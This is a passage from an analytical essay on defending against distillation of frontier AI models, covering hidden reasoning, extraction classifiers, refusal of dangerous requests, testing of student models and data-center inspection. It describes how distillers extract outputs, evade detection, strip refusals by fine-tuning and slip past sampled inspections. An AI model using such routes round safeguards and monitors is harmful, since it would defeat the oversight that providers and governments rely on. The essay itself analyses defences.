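A provider that can't identify distillers can still make its outputs less useful to them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that, because of new safeguards, distillers collect around 90% to 99% less of the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

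*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers in Anthropic's defence against distillation. The first is to give customers the model's reasoning only as a summary or in encrypted form. The second is a classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The third discourages repeated attempts. Accounts that persist get tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

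Anthropic also measured how much the hidden reasoning helps a student model. According to 许, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 of the 500 issues. But 71.8% is higher than the score of any student in the public software experiments, most of which used weaker teachers. Part of that score may reflect what the student could do before this training.

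Removing the reasoning completely has a much larger effect than summarizing it, since it left Shen and colleagues' student model below its starting score. A summary evidently keeps much of what a student model needs. To get the larger effect, a provider might have to remove explanations that its customers want to read.

Even if Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell a hundredfold, the remaining 1.5 million would be enough for a narrow dataset of about 43,000 software trajectories. Anthropic's estimate also can't include campaigns the company never noticed, so the 90% to 99% reduction may not apply to small ones.

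#### The cost to everyone else

The protection also affects developers who aren't distilling. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* describes a new check that encrypted reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other recent models. Programs that shorten a long history or change an agent's tools partway through may get an error and need rewriting. Developers can discard the earlier reasoning as a temporary fix, but this can significantly increase the output tokens they pay for.

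Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can matter, because agents send a lot of requests. If the rate applies to individual requests, a programmer whose agents send 350 a day could have a legitimate one blocked about every three days. When distillation is rare, most blocked requests could be legitimate. If one request in 10,000 came from a distiller, a classifier that caught every such request but had a 0.1% false-positive rate would block about ten legitimate requests for each one from a distiller. Anthropic says only that its rate is below 0.1%, so the true figures may be better.

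许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges these problems, including the charge for requests blocked by mistake. The company says it has also given up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away. It warns that distillers can switch to a less protected model, so one company's defences may achieve little on their own.

Overly strict defences could also harm legitimate research. Small developers depend most on legitimate distillation. Michael Kratsios criticised the Chinese campaigns in an April memorandum, but he has also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI.

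### Refusing the dangerous subject

A provider can refuse the first request, so refusal doesn't depend on volume. If the teacher won't carry out a cyberattack, there is no attack trajectory to collect. Refusal is therefore the most direct protection against someone who needs only a few thousand examples.

Anthropic has evidence that checking the content of requests works within a well-defined area. Over several weeks, a researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on dangerous strains of bird flu. The safeguards on stronger models blocked this kind of request, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judges gave mostly clerical help. Stronger cyber safeguards also led Zhipu to give up on Claude Fable, although it then turned to other models.

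A provider can go further and keep its strongest model from the general public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is generally available. That is encouraging, but some attempts may have gone undetected. An approved user could also save outputs and train on them.

Refusal works less well when the same request can serve good and bad ends. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for a stated medical purpose, and its biological classifier largely let them continue. Anthropic intended this, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from getting known biological weapons, and such compounds can also lead to painkillers and other drugs. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably determine a user's intent in such work, and it considers programmes for trusted users the only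 safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

Cybersecurity has the same problem. Security teams want help repairing flaws every day, and refusing such requests would deprive them of it. A provider that allowed the requests only for verified users would have to check identities and keep enough user data to notice misuse. Some companies and laboratories would object, and small organisations could find it harder to qualify.

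Anthropic's research on distillation raises the possibility that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject. If so, a provider could refuse every dangerous request and still pass on some of these abilities, with no suspicious content to detect. To prevent this, the provider would also have to protect the model's general reasoning.

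I think refusal is still useful because it denies a distiller the examples most likely to work. In the public experiments, students got better at hacking exercises after training on hacking trajectories but not after training on software repairs, though an unfamiliar scaffold may have hidden some of the benefit of the repair training. Nobody has shown how much hacking skill a student can gain from this kind of indirect training. Refusal doesn't help with open-weight teachers, because users can remove the refusals by further training.

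### Testing the student

Testing a model measures the skill itself, so it doesn't matter whether the student learned from 400 trajectories or 400,000, or from which teacher. US and UK government evaluators already test large open-weight models, including in their cyber assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Testing a small model can also be very cheap, as Vijay and colleagues' work on security tasks showed.

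Testers need access to the model, though. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 independently because Z.ai had published its weights. If a criminal group or a government keeps its student private, outsiders may not know it exists until they see what it does. Publishing the weights gives testers access, but nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. To prevent harm, a test has to come before release, so the developer must cooperate or the law must require it.

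A low score can also be misleading if the evaluator's scaffold is unfamiliar to the student, as it probably was for SWE-smith's students in the hacking exercises. This is especially likely with a narrow student, because it may have learned to work with only one set of tools. An evaluator without those tools could conclude that a capable model is harmless.

The tasks also have to be new to the model, which is why Lebovic used unpublished flaws. In biology, evaluators lack a quick way to check whether the model's answers are correct.

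A test of the published model is also incomplete, because other people can train it further, as Zhuo and colleagues did for hacking exercises. Evaluators could fine-tune the model in a similar way before release and test the result. For a narrow skill this would cost little, and it would measure how close the model is to having the skill, which is what matters most about an open-weight model. Evaluators would still have to guess which skills to try, and a better dataset than theirs might reveal more.

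### Inspecting data centers

Under an international agreement, inspectors could examine what a data center's chips are doing. A teacher model producing trajectories looks like any other model in use, so inspectors would need to see its inputs and outputs to find out what the work was for.

Verification researchers have proposed checking such records by re-running some of the work. The operator keeps a log of each job's inputs, outputs and model version. Inspectors choose some entries at random, repeat the calculations on hardware that both sides trust, and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences between chips. A match shows that the declared model could have produced the recorded output, so an operator would struggle to pass off one kind of job as another. This check can't reveal a job that the operator left out of the log, so inspectors also need a way to account for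 all the chips' time.

Sampling would easily find the teacher's side of a narrow project. If inspectors check a fraction f of all requests, their chance of choosing at least one of n particular requests is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If reviewers check one request in 10,000, they should see about ten of the 105,000 exchanges in the example, and will almost certainly see at least one. But each will show an agent fixing a bug, and nothing in it shows whether the customer wanted the repair, the training data or both.

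Fine-tuning is easier to recognise because it changes the model's parameters, but it is much harder to find. By Shen and colleagues' estimates, training on 3,000 trajectories takes about 84 hours on one H100. A random check of one chip-hour in 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of that training. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring that could detect even small training jobs.

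If inspectors did find the training run, the small dataset would make their work easier. SWE-Gym's entire training set is about 40 megabytes, so a program could read every example and list the skills covered. Inspectors could also search the teacher's logs for the same text to trace the data to its source. A match would be the best available evidence of purpose, because it would connect the generated text with the training run. Finding one requires access to both the training data and the teacher's logs, which may belong to different companies in different countries.

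Those records would contain other people's secrets. Among the customer requests that DeepSeek passed on to Claude, Anthropic found working credentials for a Russian government database and the full specifications of a Chinese technology company's main AI programme. No government would want foreign inspectors to read a random sample of these records. A program could examine the logs inside the data center and report only its conclusion, but both sides would have to trust the program, and it would be no better at judging intent than a provider's classifier. Some services also promise customers not to record content, so an agreement would have to override that promise.

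Inspection is also limited to the facilities that an agreement covers, and the whole example project could run on the small clusters that MIRI's draft exempts.

### Combining the checks

For a narrow dangerous skill, I would start by restricting requests about it on the strongest closed models, while giving access to verified users with a legitimate need. This restriction works from the first request. The provider should also protect the model's reasoning, to limit what a distiller can learn indirectly from permitted subjects.

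Pattern detection is more useful when refusals can give it a starting point. A provider may be able to identify a few suspicious accounts from a series of blocked cyber requests, and timing and payment records can help it find the others. People should review the results before the provider bans anyone, since a security company could produce the same pattern. Providers would need to share what they find, or a distiller could move to whichever model had the weakest safeguards.

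Developers of capable open-weight models should test them before release, both as they are and after a small fine-tuning run on the dangerous skill. A provider's safeguards have no effect once a good enough teacher can be downloaded, so this test may be the last chance to act. Data-center inspections could support such a rule by checking that large developers have declared all their models, but I wouldn't rely on them to find a project that fits on a few chips.

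This combination would still miss someone who trains a private student model on the outputs of an open-weight teacher model. It could also miss a trusted user who saves a few thousand successful runs, or a distiller whose requests look like ordinary defensive work. Training on a closed model's general reasoning outputs could still transfer some dangerous ability, and the public evidence doesn't show how much.
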